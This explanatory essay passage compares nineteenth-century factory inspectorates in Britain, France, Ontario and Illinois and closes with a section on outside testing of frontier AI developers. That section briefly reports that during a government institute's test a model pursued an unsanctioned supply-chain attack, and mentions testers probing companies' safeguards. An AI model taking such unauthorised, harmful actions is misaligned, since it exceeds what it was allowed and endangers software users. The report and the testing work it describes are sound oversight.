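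In February 1856 the Home Office asked Horner to revise a report in which he said that certain magistrates and manufacturers were deliberately defying the purpose of the fencing law. According to Martin, he refused, and he publicly answered the charge that he was enforcing the law out of malice.

### What the owners won in 1856

Magistrates had reached opposite decisions in a case about fencing machinery, and in 1856 it went to a higher court, the Court of Queen's Bench. Lord Campbell ruled that owners must obey the law strictly. The association did better in Parliament, where in April it secured a new Act, introduced by Colonel Wilson Patten. The Act required owners to fence only the shafts and gearing that women, young persons and children were likely to touch. An owner who disputed an order to fence any other part could go to arbitration.

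The inspectors warned that the new Act protected people who worked near the shafts every day and already knew the danger, but not workers sent up for an unfamiliar job. They also distrusted the arbitrators, who had to be experts in building the kind of machinery concerned. Horner said these engineers knew how a shaft worked but had seldom seen how it injured people, and many sold machines to mill owners. The inspectors therefore stopped issuing any order that could lead to arbitration, which left the fencing of high shafts largely up to the owners.

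Martin calls Horner's long campaign for fencing "mainly successful", while Hutchins and Harrison conclude that the manufacturers got their way over the high shafts. Hutchins and Harrison are right about the shafts, because the Act removed most of what the inspectors had just won in court. But the owners did not get longer hours, weaker rights of entry for inspectors or Horner's dismissal, and over the next ten years Parliament extended the Factory Acts to many other industries.

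## How did inspectors enforce the law, and did it work?

The early inspectors usually explained the rules to an owner first, then warned him, and prosecuted mainly if he ignored the warning or broke a promise. Martin calls this an "informal principle of minimal prosecution" and finds that Horner followed it as much as his colleagues did, although owners thought him the strictest of the four.

After 1850 most textile mills seem to have kept to the legal hours. But historians disagree about whether the Acts reduced the number of working children, and the accident figures are too unreliable to show whether mills became safer.

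### From advice to prosecution

Horner put a lot of work into explaining the law. In 1834 he published a pamphlet, *The Factories' Regulation Act Explained*, and after every new Act he wrote to all the mill occupiers to explain it. In 1850 he proposed rewriting the official summary of the law in words that workers would understand at once. Each workplace would get only the clauses that applied to it, with the crucial ones underlined or in larger type. The government's lawyers would not agree, but in 1876 a royal commission recommended simplified extracts of this kind.

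Advice took little effort, and it was enough for an owner who had misunderstood a rule. With others, Horner used his personal influence and asked them to promise to stop.

Martin attributes this patience partly to loopholes in the law and partly to the inspectors' need to keep working with people who wanted very different things from them. She also accepts that Horner felt an affinity with manufacturers, so we cannot tell how much of his restraint was strategic.

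Under the *Factories Act 1833*, an offender who did not pay his fine could go to prison for two months. Inspectors gave the money from fines to factory schools. Horner sometimes specified the books a school should have, and once granted £50 for globes and £10 to a Manchester college for teaching music.

### Horner's first five weeks in Lancashire

Horner was much less patient when he moved to Lancashire in 1836. On 2 August he wrote in a family letter that a great many people were violating the Act and that "nothing will stop this but some good examples". Cawood reports that Horner had inspected 596 mills and begun prosecutions against 114 owners within five weeks of starting.

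Horner needed his superintendents' help to keep up this pace of about twenty mills a day, and he had five superintendents by that December. If all five were already working in the summer, he and they each covered three or four mills in a ten-hour day, with about three hours for each mill and the journey to it.

In that time an official could read the registers, compare them with the age certificates and ask some questions, but he could not follow a child through a working day. Superintendents could not yet enter the workrooms. In most of the 596 mills, the visiting official probably saw the owner's paperwork but not the children at their machines.

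Horner still prosecuted the equivalent of nearly one owner in five. Such quick checks would catch careless owners but miss those who kept convincing false registers, so the true share of lawbreakers was probably higher. But he may have sent his men to the worst mills first, and some of the charges were probably for faulty records rather than overwork.

Prosecution was fairly common elsewhere too, even though inspectors dealt with many offences privately. Lord Ashley told the Commons that, according to the inspectors' reports for 1835, the courts had convicted one mill owner in eleven (Jeans, *Factory Act Legislation*, 1892).

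Horner's examples may have had some effect. In his report of January 1839, reproduced by The Peel Web, he wrote that most mills "fairly observed" the main provisions but that he had needed to prosecute in many other cases. He expected little improvement until Parliament corrected the law. Horner was judging his own district, but his wish for a stronger Act gave him a reason not to exaggerate how well the existing one was working.

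### Why inspectors stopped trying cases

Until 1844 an inspector could try the cases he brought and could order a constable to find him somewhere to hold court. Section 2 of the *Factories Act 1844* forbade inspectors to act as magistrates. They could still summon witnesses, but ordinary magistrates now decided every case.

Martin writes that the inspectors lost their early powers gradually, sometimes at their own request. An inspector might have wanted to stop judging cases because owners could call any conviction unfair when the accuser was also the judge. The power also made persuasion harder, because an owner who asked an inspector for advice about a doubtful practice could end up being tried for it by the same man.

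The change left inspectors dependent on local magistrates, and Horner sometimes regretted it. In March 1850, after magistrates refused to convict an owner who had left high shafts unfenced, he angrily demanded that the Home Secretary condemn their decision as illegal, but without success. Separating the inspector from the judge was still the better arrangement, because a conviction carried more weight when it came from an independent court. But Lancashire had too few magistrates who were independent of the mill owners.

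### Publicity

Inspectors could also expose offenders in their half-yearly reports. The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces part of a list of prosecutions from 1862. The list gives each owner's name and address, the offence, the fine and the names of the magistrates, so readers could see which courts were lenient. In his January 1837 report, Horner criticised the magistrates of Bury, Rochdale and Huddersfield for abusing their power to reduce penalties.

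Newspapers brought the reports to many more readers, and some investigated factory work themselves. Between 1849 and 1851 the *Morning Chronicle* ran a series of letters about working life that described the dangers of unfenced machinery. MPs who wanted stronger laws used the inspectors' recommendations in debates, and eventually even Home Secretaries quoted Horner's reports. In 1836 the *London and Westminster Review* proposed that the inspectors answer directly to Parliament, so that ministers could not interfere with them, but they stayed under the Home Office.

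Cawood believes the press helped turn public opinion against the mistreatment of vulnerable workers. This is plausible, but his evidence covers what newspapers printed, not how owners behaved afterwards. Bad publicity matters most when it comes from people whose opinion the offender values. Many Manchester owners could read a friendly account in the *Manchester Guardian*, and so many of them had been prosecuted that prosecution cannot have been a great disgrace.

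Publicity probably had more effect on Parliament. The inspectors spent years describing how relays defeated the law, and Parliament acted in 1850. But publicity also made Horner enemies among ministers as well as owners.

### Small fines and high conviction rates

Six owners appear on the 1862 list. Five had kept people at work after the legal finishing time, and the sixth, William Kirk, had employed two young persons without surgeons' certificates.

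| Owner and place | People illegally employed | Fine | Costs | Cases withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Jones, near Bridgend | 3 | £1 | £1 | 2 |
| John Jones, near Newbridge | 4 | £1 | £1 10s 3d | 3 |
| William Llewellyn, near Neath | 5 | £2 | £3 9s | 4 |
| John Howell, near Blackwood | 4 | £1 | £2 15s | 3 |
| Samuel Harris, near Abergavenny | 4 | None | £1 14s | All |
| William Kirk, Burnley | 2 | £3 | £1 | 1 |

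Assuming one case per worker, the courts imposed fines in five of the 22 cases, and the inspectors withdrew the other 17 once the owners had paid the costs. The fines came to £8 and the costs to more than £11, so the six owners paid an average of less than 18 shillings for each person they had employed illegally.

These bargains helped both sides. The inspector recovered his costs without having to prove several similar charges, and the owner paid one fine instead of four or five. The inspector could also consider an owner's circumstances. He dropped one of the summonses against Kirk because trade was bad, at a time when the American Civil War had cut off much of Lancashire's cotton.

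None of the six owners was acquitted. An official who counted only the cases that magistrates decided could therefore report a 100 per cent conviction rate, although fewer than a quarter of the listed offences had led to a fine. The list also leaves out every offence that inspectors missed or handled with a warning. It covers only six owners, mostly in South Wales, and is too narrow to show how common such bargains were across the country.

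National figures from later in the century show a similarly high success rate. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary told the Commons in August 1895 that magistrates had dismissed 75 of the previous year's 3,220 cases. That is 2.3 per cent, though he described it as less than 3½ per cent. He also said that no inspector could prosecute without the consent of the chief inspector or the district's superintending inspector. Senior officials could therefore stop weak cases before they reached court.

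The law had also become clearer. Horner won one of seven prosecutions in 1849, during the dispute over relays, partly because he was willing to bring difficult cases. An inspector who avoided such cases would have won more often, but without challenging the relay system.

### The historians' dispute

Scholars have disagreed since the 1970s about how to interpret the inspectors' restraint. The sociologist W. G. Carson argued that so many respectable owners broke the Acts that punishing them all would have branded much of the manufacturing class as criminals. In his account, inspectors prosecuted only the worst offenders and came to treat other breaches as a normal part of running a mill.

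Peter Bartrip and P. T. Fenn argued in 1980 that persuasion was a rational use of a very small staff. A warning took a few minutes, while a prosecution could take days and might still end in an acquittal or a £1 fine. An inspector who warned most offenders and prosecuted a few could probably get more mills to obey than one who spent his time in court. But his warnings would work only if owners believed he would prosecute them for ignoring him.

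Both explanations predict few prosecutions, so the number of cases is no help in choosing between them. The offences that inspectors excused are more useful evidence. Horner's choices fit Bartrip and Fenn's account fairly well. He let people off mainly when an offence was trivial or hard to prove, and he prosecuted the respectable Ashworths. Stuart's general leniency towards owners fits Carson's account better.

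The two accounts could also both be true over a longer period. Inspectors may have adopted persuasion because they were short of staff, and owners who received repeated warnings may then have concluded that the offences were not serious.

A. E. Peacock opened a second dispute with a 1984 article arguing that most prosecutions under the Acts between 1833 and 1855 succeeded. This challenged the familiar picture of hostile magistrates defeating the inspectors. Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985). Nardinelli suggested an explanation for the success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985), and Peacock asked in *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985) whether there was now a "hidden consensus".

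Historians have not settled whether the courts applied the Acts fairly. Peacock's point is a useful correction to Horner's angriest complaints about magistrates, which are easy to quote but may not be typical. But a successful prosecution shows only that a court accepted the inspector's case. Where inspectors had learned not to bring cases that local magistrates would reject, the magistrates could have weakened the law considerably without acquitting many people. Low fines, which a conviction rate does not record, weakened it further.

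### Did mills keep to the legal hours?

Jeans thought that effective factory legislation began in 1850, "and practically not till then". She said that mills generally kept within a twelve-hour day between 1844 and 1847, but probably as much because trade was poor as because inspectors had improved. Owners with few orders had no reason to run their machines late. When trade recovered, owners had the most to gain by breaking the law, and it failed as relays spread.

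The fixed working day of 1850 held up much better. Jeans believed a Board of Trade return showed that ten and a half hours had been the general rule in the textile trades ever since. Men also benefited, though the Act did not limit their hours. This is the best evidence that enforcement worked, because it covers both good and bad years for trade.

Laws worked less well when compliance was harder to check. Jeans calls the 1845 Act on cloth-printing works "a dead letter" and says the 1860 Act on bleaching and dyeing allowed so much overtime that it was practically useless. The difference suggests that clear rules mattered at least as much as active inspectors.

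Many workers credited Horner personally. After he died in 1864, representatives of the Lancashire spinners wrote to his daughters to praise his impartiality and his firmness in defending the laws that protected their wives and children. Horner did not think he had changed the owners' minds. In December 1859, just after retiring, he told Edwin Chadwick that "nine-tenths of the employers of children care nothing about them". If he was even roughly right, many owners obeyed because they had to.

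### Did the Acts reduce child labour?

According to official figures, the number of children under thirteen working in textile mills fell sharply soon after the inspectors arrived, from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. Their share of the workforce fell from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent, and by 1850 it was 6.8 per cent.

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli used these figures, but in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) he argued that child labour was already declining before 1833. Machines that broke fewer threads needed fewer children to mend them, and better-paid parents could afford to keep their children out of the mill. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4165* (2023), he concludes that the Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor".

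The spread of steam power was part of this change, because steam mills employed proportionally fewer children than water mills. Nardinelli cautiously estimates that in 1835 children made up 14 per cent of workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills. We can use his figures to estimate how much of the early fall steam could explain. If every water mill had switched to steam and hired like the average steam mill, the overall share of children would have dropped from 15.9 to 14 per cent, or about two percentage points. Even if the share in all mills had been as low as Manchester's 11 per cent, the drop would have been about five points.

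The recorded drop between 1835 and 1838 was eight points. Most water mills did not disappear in those three years, and family incomes are unlikely to have risen fast enough to explain the rest of the drop. The law is therefore the most likely cause of much of the recorded drop, even if Nardinelli is right about the longer period.

Nardinelli treats the 1835 figures as predating enforcement, but the convictions Jeans reports for that year suggest that inspectors had already started enforcing the law. Some owners may therefore have dismissed children before the count, in which case the law's full effect was larger than the figures show.

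Some of the recorded fall in the number of child workers was probably not real, because after 1833 a mill's records listed a twelve-year-old with a false certificate as thirteen, too old to be counted as a child. Nobody knows how many of the 23,000 children missing from the count had really left the mills.

*Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) challenges the idea that child labour had declined so far by mid-century. It compares the age certificates and school records of children at two large cotton businesses, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt Mills in Derbyshire, with the 1851 census. The census recorded only about two-thirds of these children as mill workers. Householders were particularly likely to leave out younger children's jobs, perhaps because their wages were small or because they had started work below the legal age.

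They then used this result to correct the census for England and Wales. If the census missed a third of child workers, but only in cotton, there were about 58,000 children under thirteen in the textile industries in 1851. If it missed the same share in all textiles, there were about 72,000. Both estimates are higher than the inspectors' total for 1835.

The study's main method gives just under 30,000 children in the whole cotton industry. As a check, the study also used the ratio of children to men at Quarry Bank, which had 36 children and 165 men in the spring of 1851. Applied to the whole industry, that ratio of one child for about every four and a half men gives about 34,000 children.

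The correction is convincing for cotton mills, but the comparison with the inspectors' figures is less reliable. The census classified textile workers mainly by material, such as cotton or wool, so its figures could include children who worked at home or in small workshops that inspectors never visited. The mill records that You and Tertzakian use also begin only in 1838, so child employment could have fallen sharply between 1835 and 1838 and then recovered as the industry grew.

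By the Strutt Mills' own figures, children made up 17.9 per cent of the workforce in 1838, 22 per cent in 1841 and 11.5 per cent in March 1844. You and Tertzakian see no clear decline in this period, but the fall of almost half after 1841 seems to deserve more attention than they give it. The 1844 Act cannot explain that fall, since Parliament had not yet passed it. The number of children was fairly stable from 1845 to 1860, and the largest fall came after 1860.

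Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, objects to Nardinelli's underlying theory because she doubts that a model of individuals making sensible economic choices realistically explains how young children ended up in appalling workplaces. Her later study of working-class autobiographies, cited by You and Tertzakian, found that child labour increased between the 1790s and the 1850s. If so, the Act of 1833 did not simply follow a decline that the market had already brought about.

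The number of working children is also a poor measure of whether the Acts succeeded. Parliament had banned only the youngest children from mills, and it wanted shorter hours and some schooling for the others. The 1844 Act lowered the minimum age to eight, but it limited most children to six and a half hours' work a day and required three hours at school. An owner could obey by replacing one full-day child with two "half-timers", which would double the number of children while halving each child's hours.

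Quarry Bank employed half-timers and kept records of their schooling. It paid them 1s 3d a week, half a full-time worker's starting wage, although their legal working day was more than half as long as a full-timer's. Owners could therefore obey the law and still get cheap labour.

Sometimes an Act increased child labour for a while. In 1874 Parliament raised the minimum age from eight to ten but exempted children who had started work before 1875. Many families sent their children into the mills early to qualify for the exemption. The Acts also did nothing for most working children. Even after You and Tertzakian's larger correction, fewer than a quarter of employed children aged eight to twelve worked in textiles in 1851. Many of the others worked on farms, which factory inspectors did not visit.

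### Did the Act favour large steam mills?

Some owners may have gained from regulation. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that the Act of 1833 favoured large steam-powered mills over smaller water-powered ones. Water mills relied more on children and needed long or irregular hours to make up for time lost when streams ran low. Limits on children's hours and night work therefore cost them more. If they produced less cloth as a result, prices would rise and the steam mills could earn more.

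Nardinelli's figures support part of this argument. Children's share of the workforce was at least 1.5 times as high in water mills as in steam mills, and in some places three times as high. The royal commission also got the idea of government inspectors largely from manufacturers who wanted their rivals' hours cut. But the Act allowed mills some extra time after droughts, which reduced water mills' disadvantage.

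A mill's size may have mattered more than its technology (You and Tertzakian). A large mill could afford to set up a school, pay the fees and organise children in shifts, so it could keep employing them legally. Quarry Bank, which had grown up around water power, did this successfully. A small mill might find it easier to stop hiring children or to break the law.

Marvel's argument does not show that the inspectors worked for the large owners, and large firms helped pay for the campaign to remove Horner in 1855. A law can help big firms against small ones and still protect children. But inspectors had to remember that an owner who praised strict enforcement might be hoping it would hurt his competitors.

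### Accidents

Owners had to fence dangerous machinery from 1844, but even the figures for fatal accidents cannot isolate the effect of safety laws, as Bartrip (1983) explains in *State Intervention in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*. Researchers can allow for busy and slack years in trade. It is much harder to allow for safer machines, better medical care and a growing belief that workers' lives mattered, all of which could have reduced deaths even without inspectors.

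Changes in reporting make the problem worse. Suppose mills have 1,000 accidents in a year and report 400 of them. Inspectors then make owners fence their machines and report accidents more fully. The next year the mills have 800 accidents and report 600. The true number has fallen by a fifth, but the official figure has risen by half. A critic could cite the official figure to claim that inspection had made mills more dangerous.

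The official accident total could also fall without any machine becoming safer, as it would have under the inspectors' 1859 proposal to stop the reporting of minor accidents. Deaths are a better measure than minor injuries because they are harder to hide, but they were also much rarer, so their number could vary a lot from year to year by chance.

Bartrip adds that a law may persuade some owners to obey even if no inspector visits, and that nobody can measure this compliance directly. An inspectorate could therefore have prevented many injuries without being able to prove it. It could also have taken credit for improvements that engineers and doctors made.

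## What happened where other governments designed inspection differently?

In 1833 Britain gave its inspectors salaries, a right of entry and the power to make rules at the same time, so we cannot tell from British history alone which of these mattered most. France tried unpaid inspectors before paid ones, and later chose inspectors by examination. Ontario's inspectors had wide powers but rarely took anyone to court. In Illinois the chief inspector, Florence Kelley, prosecuted hundreds of employers before she lost her job when the governor changed.

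### France's unpaid inspectors

When France drafted a child labour law in 1841, some politicians wanted a special corps of inspectors, while others wanted to give the work to existing officials, such as school inspectors and police commissioners. Parliament left the choice to the government, which set up unpaid local commissions of former manufacturers, officials, clergymen and people known for their charity.

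Bouquet's 1895 report, *Organisation de l'inspection des fabriques en France*, calls the results almost nil. In 1847 Baron Dupin told the upper house that the law was failing because France had no inspectors as "powerful, independent and respected" as England's. He proposed four paid inspectors general who would rotate among four districts. Rotation might have prevented a split like Britain's between Horner's Lancashire and Stuart's Scotland. The upper house voted for paid inspectors on 21 February 1848, but a revolution began the next day and the bill went no further.

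In 1868 the government gave the job to the state's mining engineers. They had the expertise and authority that the volunteers lacked, but they were too busy with their ordinary work to do much about child labour.

### Fifteen salaried inspectors

In France, a law of 1874 created 15 salaried divisional inspectors, and a later one raised the number to 21. The government chose each from a list of three names drawn up by a national commission. Candidates had to be qualified engineers, have run a factory of at least 100 workers for five years, or have spent three years as a local inspector, but they did not sit an examination. France therefore sought inspectors with industrial experience, which Britain's Factory Office had blamed in 1856 for its worst deputies.

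Parliament expected the elected councils of the departments, France's equivalent of counties, to hire many more inspectors. By 1892 only 20 of the 87 departments had done so. They employed 73 inspectors, 31 of them in the department that included Paris. Some councils used the post to reward past services. In six departments the post went to primary school inspectors, who received a small supplement and, according to Bouquet, hardly bothered with factories. Local inspectors tended to follow the council that paid them rather than the divisional inspector who was supposed to direct them.

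The 1874 law kept the volunteer commissions and let them enter factories and supervise the inspectors. Most soon stopped functioning, but those in Paris were so active that owners complained of constant visits and conflicting interpretations of the law. One deputy warned that a manufacturer on a commission could learn a competitor's secrets, and Parliament abolished the commissions in 1892.

The salaried inspectors did much more than the volunteers had. They visited 10,041 establishments in 1876 and 69,951 in 1891, which was a little over half of those the law covered. Over those sixteen years they filed 4,231 formal reports of violations, or one for about every 175 establishments visited. The fines came to just over 50,000 francs, about 12 francs a report. Bouquet believes that serious violations became rarer, but his figures measure the inspectors' work, not employers' behavior.

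### Recruitment by examination

In November 1892 Parliament put all the inspectors under the state. The new service had 11 divisional inspectors, with 76 men and 16 women below them. Recruits, normally aged 26 to 35, took a competitive examination in labour law, industrial hygiene and chemistry, mechanics, workshop safety, and some administrative and criminal law. Women did not have to take mechanics, because they would inspect only all-female workshops without engines. The examiners also marked candidates on tact and composure.

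Candidates no longer needed an engineering degree, but having one earned them 30 extra points out of 400. Those who passed served a year on probation and could later rise to divisional inspector. Bouquet says the government wanted to make inspection a real career rather than a refuge for people who had failed in industry.

Inspectors could enter workplaces, question workers, demand documents and report violations for prosecution. They swore to keep manufacturing secrets. The minister told them to prefer prevention to punishment. Under safety rules made in 1893, they had to give an employer at least a month's written notice before reporting him. Divisional inspectors checked their subordinates' work by revisiting some of the same factories.

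*Les résultats affichés par l'inspection du travail sous la IIIe République* (Guérard, 2007) reports that the French labour inspectorate's 103 inspectors made 141,132 visits in 1900. They averaged about 1,370 each, although they had no clerks and worked from home. The total is twice the number of establishments visited in 1891, but it includes return visits, and new laws had extended inspection to more workplaces. The ministry had begun to publish each inspector's total, but it soon stopped because the rankings encouraged inspectors to compete for high numbers and perhaps to fake them.

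The examination cannot explain much of the increase, because the same reform ended the councils' control over local inspectors and let existing inspectors stay without sitting the examination. Guérard also finds that the courts mostly supported the inspectors before 1914, an advantage Horner had often lacked in Lancashire.

### Ontario's reluctant prosecutors

Ontario passed a factory act in 1884 but did not bring it into force until December 1886. Manufacturers feared that a single inspector would favour labour, while the unions wanted many local ones. Tucker (1988) describes in *Making The Workplace 'Safe' in Capitalism* how the government settled on three inspectors. Robert Barber was a manufacturer, James Brown was a mechanic and union activist, and O. A. Rocque was a former Ottawa alderman who seems to have owed his post purely to patronage. Each earned $1,000 a year plus expenses. In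 1895 the government added Margaret Carlyle to inspect the work of women and children, at half the men's pay. By 1901 the four inspectors had 6,543 establishments to cover, or more than 1,600 each.

The inspectors could enter factories without a warrant, question workers, demand records and order improvements. A court could fine an owner up to $500 or imprison him for a year if he endangered his workers. In practice most fines were under $5, and the highest was $25.

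From 1888 to 1900 the inspectors prosecuted 35 charges, four of them against parents, and in four of those years they prosecuted nobody. Over the same period they recorded 207 fatal accidents and 2,632 serious injuries, but they never charged an employer with causing one by breaking the safety rules. They could not blame the courts for the small number of prosecutions, because the courts convicted on 20 of the charges, gave defendants time to comply in nine cases and acquitted outright in only three.

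Brown brought 31 of the 35 charges, although he had the same powers and salary as Barber and fewer factories in a less industrial district. He thought that long hours, piecework and faster machines caused many accidents, whereas Barber mostly blamed careless workers and trusted employers to fix problems. Barber also believed the government wanted enforcement with "as little friction and annoyance as possible". When a royal commission asked Brown whether he had instructions to persuade rather than prosecute, the chairman objected to the question and Brown never answered it.

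The two men also disagreed about what the law required. In 1899 a Toronto union complained about dust in metal-polishing shops. Barber found no shop bad enough for him to act without a complaint, while Brown brought in a public health official and recommended a general order to install fans. In 1898 unions in Brantford had asked for fans in several factories there. Barber told his minister that they only wanted to annoy a company that refused to recognise them, and the minister did not order him to act until March 1900.

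Tucker accepts that the inspectors had too little time and money to rely mainly on prosecution, which is how Bartrip and Fenn explain the British inspectors' restraint. But he argues that this shortage cannot explain why they almost gave up prosecution, and that persuasion as Barber practised it closely resembled capture. Brown's record strongly supports the point about the shortage. The claim of capture is less certain, because capture implies that an inspector comes to side with the firms he inspects, and Barber may have kept the views he held as a manufacturer. Tucker also considers the accident data too crude to show whether workers in Brown's district were safer.

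### Cooperation in the American states

Most American states also preferred cooperation, including New York and Massachusetts, which had strong laws and well-supported inspectors. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Inspection, Enforcement, Compliance* gives Connecticut as an example of successful cooperation. Inspectors there found violations in an average of 50 per cent of factories from 1887 to 1895, but in only 18 per cent from 1897 to 1905, although the law had become stricter. By then manufacturers were building guards into most new machines, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

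Other states went further and relied on advice alone. Minnesota's inspector had almost no power to enforce his recommendations, but he claimed as much compliance as inspectors who had that power. Indiana's factory act of 1897 turned out to be legally defective because its title mentioned only women and children. The inspector issued orders under it anyway, and employers carried out about 88 per cent of them. Missouri required its larger cities to provide their own inspectors, and those that did gave the work to clerks and policemen. St Louis provided nobody, yet state inspectors reported good compliance there.

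These results suggest that many employers would fix a hazard once somebody pointed it out. But the results come largely from the inspectors themselves, who had good reason to report success. Some of Indiana's employers may not have known that the orders had no legal force. In New York, one inspector complained that owners waited for a second visit, which might not come for a year or more. New Jersey avoided that problem. Its Chief Inspector of Factories and Workshops reported in 1892 that his deputies had averaged four visits to each of 1,959 factories.

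### Florence Kelley in Illinois

Kelley lived at Hull House, a centre for social reformers in a poor part of Chicago, and had investigated the city's clothing sweatshops. According to the Illinois Courts, she lobbied for the Illinois factory law of 1893, and Governor John Altgeld then appointed her to enforce it. The law provided for an assistant and ten deputies, five of whom had to be women (*Child-Labor and the Illinois Law*, in *Hull-House Maps and Papers*, 1895).

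The law banned children under fourteen from factories and limited women to eight hours' work a day. An employer could hire a child of fourteen or fifteen only with a parent's sworn statement of the child's age. Inspectors could enter workshops, demand these statements, and send home a child whom no doctor would certify as fit. They could prosecute in any competent court, and fines ranged from $3 to $100. Unlike inspectors in other industrial states, they had no authority over dangerous machinery.

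Inspection began in July 1893. The first prosecution in Kelley's record, reproduced by the archive publisher Alexander Street, dates from 21 October, when a coatmaker paid $5 and costs for employing a child without the sworn statement. Kelley's *Third Annual Report* gives the totals that followed.

| Year | Places inspected | Employers convicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 (part) | 2,362 | 23 |
| 1894 | 3,440 | 81 |
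| 1895 | 4,540 | 278 |

The 278 employers convicted in 1895 had committed 542 violations, 408 of them for employing a child without the sworn statement. Parents could lie in the statement, just as they had lied to British surgeons, but an inspector could prove at once that it was missing. Kelley prosecuted every employer who could not produce it, whereas Barber, in Ontario, had let off employers he found without the required age certificates because he expected them to learn.

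Fines averaged only about $2 a violation because courts often charged only costs. Kelley thought the arrest and trial still had some deterrent effect, since only ten defendants were convicted twice that year. But she admitted she lacked the money for frequent visits, so her deputies may have missed repeat offences.

Kelley argued the Chicago cases herself, which saved lawyers' fees and let her bring offenders to court quickly. She had been studying law in the evenings and qualified in June 1895. Britain's Factory Office had refused to test its recruits on the law. Kelley's results suggest this was a mistake, at least for inspectors who ran their own prosecutions.

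She lost all eleven cases in Alton and all seven in Streator, both glass-making towns, although she considered the evidence complete in several of them. Alton's mayor had acted as the glass company's lawyer while in office. The company's president had told her that if he had to obey the law, he would close the furnaces and leave his workers to the soup kitchen.

### The court ruling and Kelley's dismissal

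In March 1895 the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the eight-hour limit for women in *Ritchie v. People*, a case the Illinois Manufacturers' Association had brought to challenge Kelley's office. The court held that the limit violated the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Kelley wrote that girls of fourteen could now work twenty hours at a stretch, and that some did.

Northwestern University's *March, 1895* notes that the ruling left the child labour ban and the inspectors' powers intact. Most of Kelley's convictions that year were for offences involving children. She also helped to undo the ruling. In 1908 she and a colleague compiled the evidence for *Muller v. Oregon*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a ten-hour limit for women. The Illinois court accepted a similar law in 1910, according to Northwestern University's *3 Pivotal Court Cases*.

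Florence Kelley lost her post as inspector for political reasons. The encyclopedia entry *Kelley, Florence (1859–1932)* dates her removal to 1897, after John Tanner had replaced Altgeld as governor. Her successor, Louis Arrington, signed the report for 1898. We would need to see the convictions under Arrington to know how much difference her removal made.

### Pay, examinations and job security

| Inspectorate | Staff | How they got the job | Recorded enforcement |
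|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1841–74 | Unpaid commissions | Government chose local volunteers | Almost none |
| France, 1876–91 | 15, later 21, plus local inspectors | Shortlist, or choice of local council | About 264 violation reports a year |
| France, 1900 | 103 | Examination, except for those already in post | 141,132 visits |
| Ontario, 1888–1900 | 3, later 4 | Political appointment | Fewer than 3 charges a year |
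| Illinois, 1895 | 12 | Governor chose the chief | 278 employers convicted |

The case for paid inspectors is the strongest of the three. Britain and France each tried volunteers first, got very little from them, and saw far more activity once they paid people to inspect. But the mining engineers and school inspectors also had state salaries, and they achieved little because inspection was an extra duty. The deciding factor seems to have been making inspection somebody's whole job. St Louis is the exception, though the evidence for it is weak.

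The evidence on examinations is much weaker, because France changed several things at once in 1892. Patronage and political appointment produced good inspectors, such as Horner, Brown and Kelley, as well as bad ones, such as Stuart and Rocque. An examination might have kept out the worst, but it could also have missed the best, since Brown and Kelley stood out for their willingness to confront employers, which no written examination tests.

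Job security would have protected Kelley, but also a lenient inspector equally well. Kelley's dismissal shows how easily a new government could remove a strict inspector. But Brown, also a political appointee, was still inspecting in 1902, and Barber kept his post for as long as the period Tucker studied.

A comparison of five inspectorates cannot establish cause and effect. They enforced different laws in different economies, and they counted visits, reports and convictions, none of which shows how many employers obeyed. Accident reports are no better a measure, since employers had reported only five of the 50 accidents Barber discovered in his first year.

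Comparisons within one place are more informative because fewer other things differ. Brown and Barber worked under the same law and government, so the difference in how often they prosecuted is good evidence that an inspector's own beliefs affected the decision. Under the same statute and with the same staff, Kelley won regularly in Chicago but never in Alton or Streator. This suggests that even a determined inspector could do little where the local court would not convict.

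## Who checks frontier AI developers today?

In December 2026, most outside checks on frontier AI developers still need the developer's consent. The main exception is in the European Union. Since August, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine a company that refuses. Illinois has passed a law that requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The British and American governments both have institutes that test AI models, but neither institute can force a company to hand one over.

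### Government institutes that test by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in early 2025. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes it as the national body for research on advanced AI and for evaluating models. In 2025 the institute advertised an entirely public budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, whereas none of the first four factory inspectors was an engineer or a doctor.

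The AI Security Institute does a different job from an inspector's because it has no law on frontier models to enforce. It describes its purpose as giving governments scientific knowledge about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, its findings inform policy and help companies decide how to release their models safely. The factory inspector Horner also preferred to start with advice, but an owner who ignored him could end up in court.

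AISI can still gain substantial access to companies through voluntary agreements. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker describes voluntary work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025, in which government testers helped find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. AISI said that developers had given it deep access to their systems. Google DeepMind has also signed a research agreement with AISI. But a company can narrow or end this access, and it has most reason to do so when it has something to hide.

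AISI's tests also carry a risk that mill visits never did. During one of them, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. AISI published an examination of why the model did this in October 2026. Earlier that month, it had described recent changes to make its testing more secure, and the work that remained. Anyone who gives AI inspectors the right to run dangerous models will also need to check how safely the inspectors run them.

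On 12 October AISI set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. It said it would work with industry to develop them, but it cannot require any company to adopt them. The UK's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* repeated a manifesto commitment to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" and to strengthen the institute. More than two years after the King's Speech announced this plan, AISI still depends on companies' cooperation.

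Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Department of Commerce and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI took part in the same voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress has given it no power to demand a model.

### The EU's AI Office

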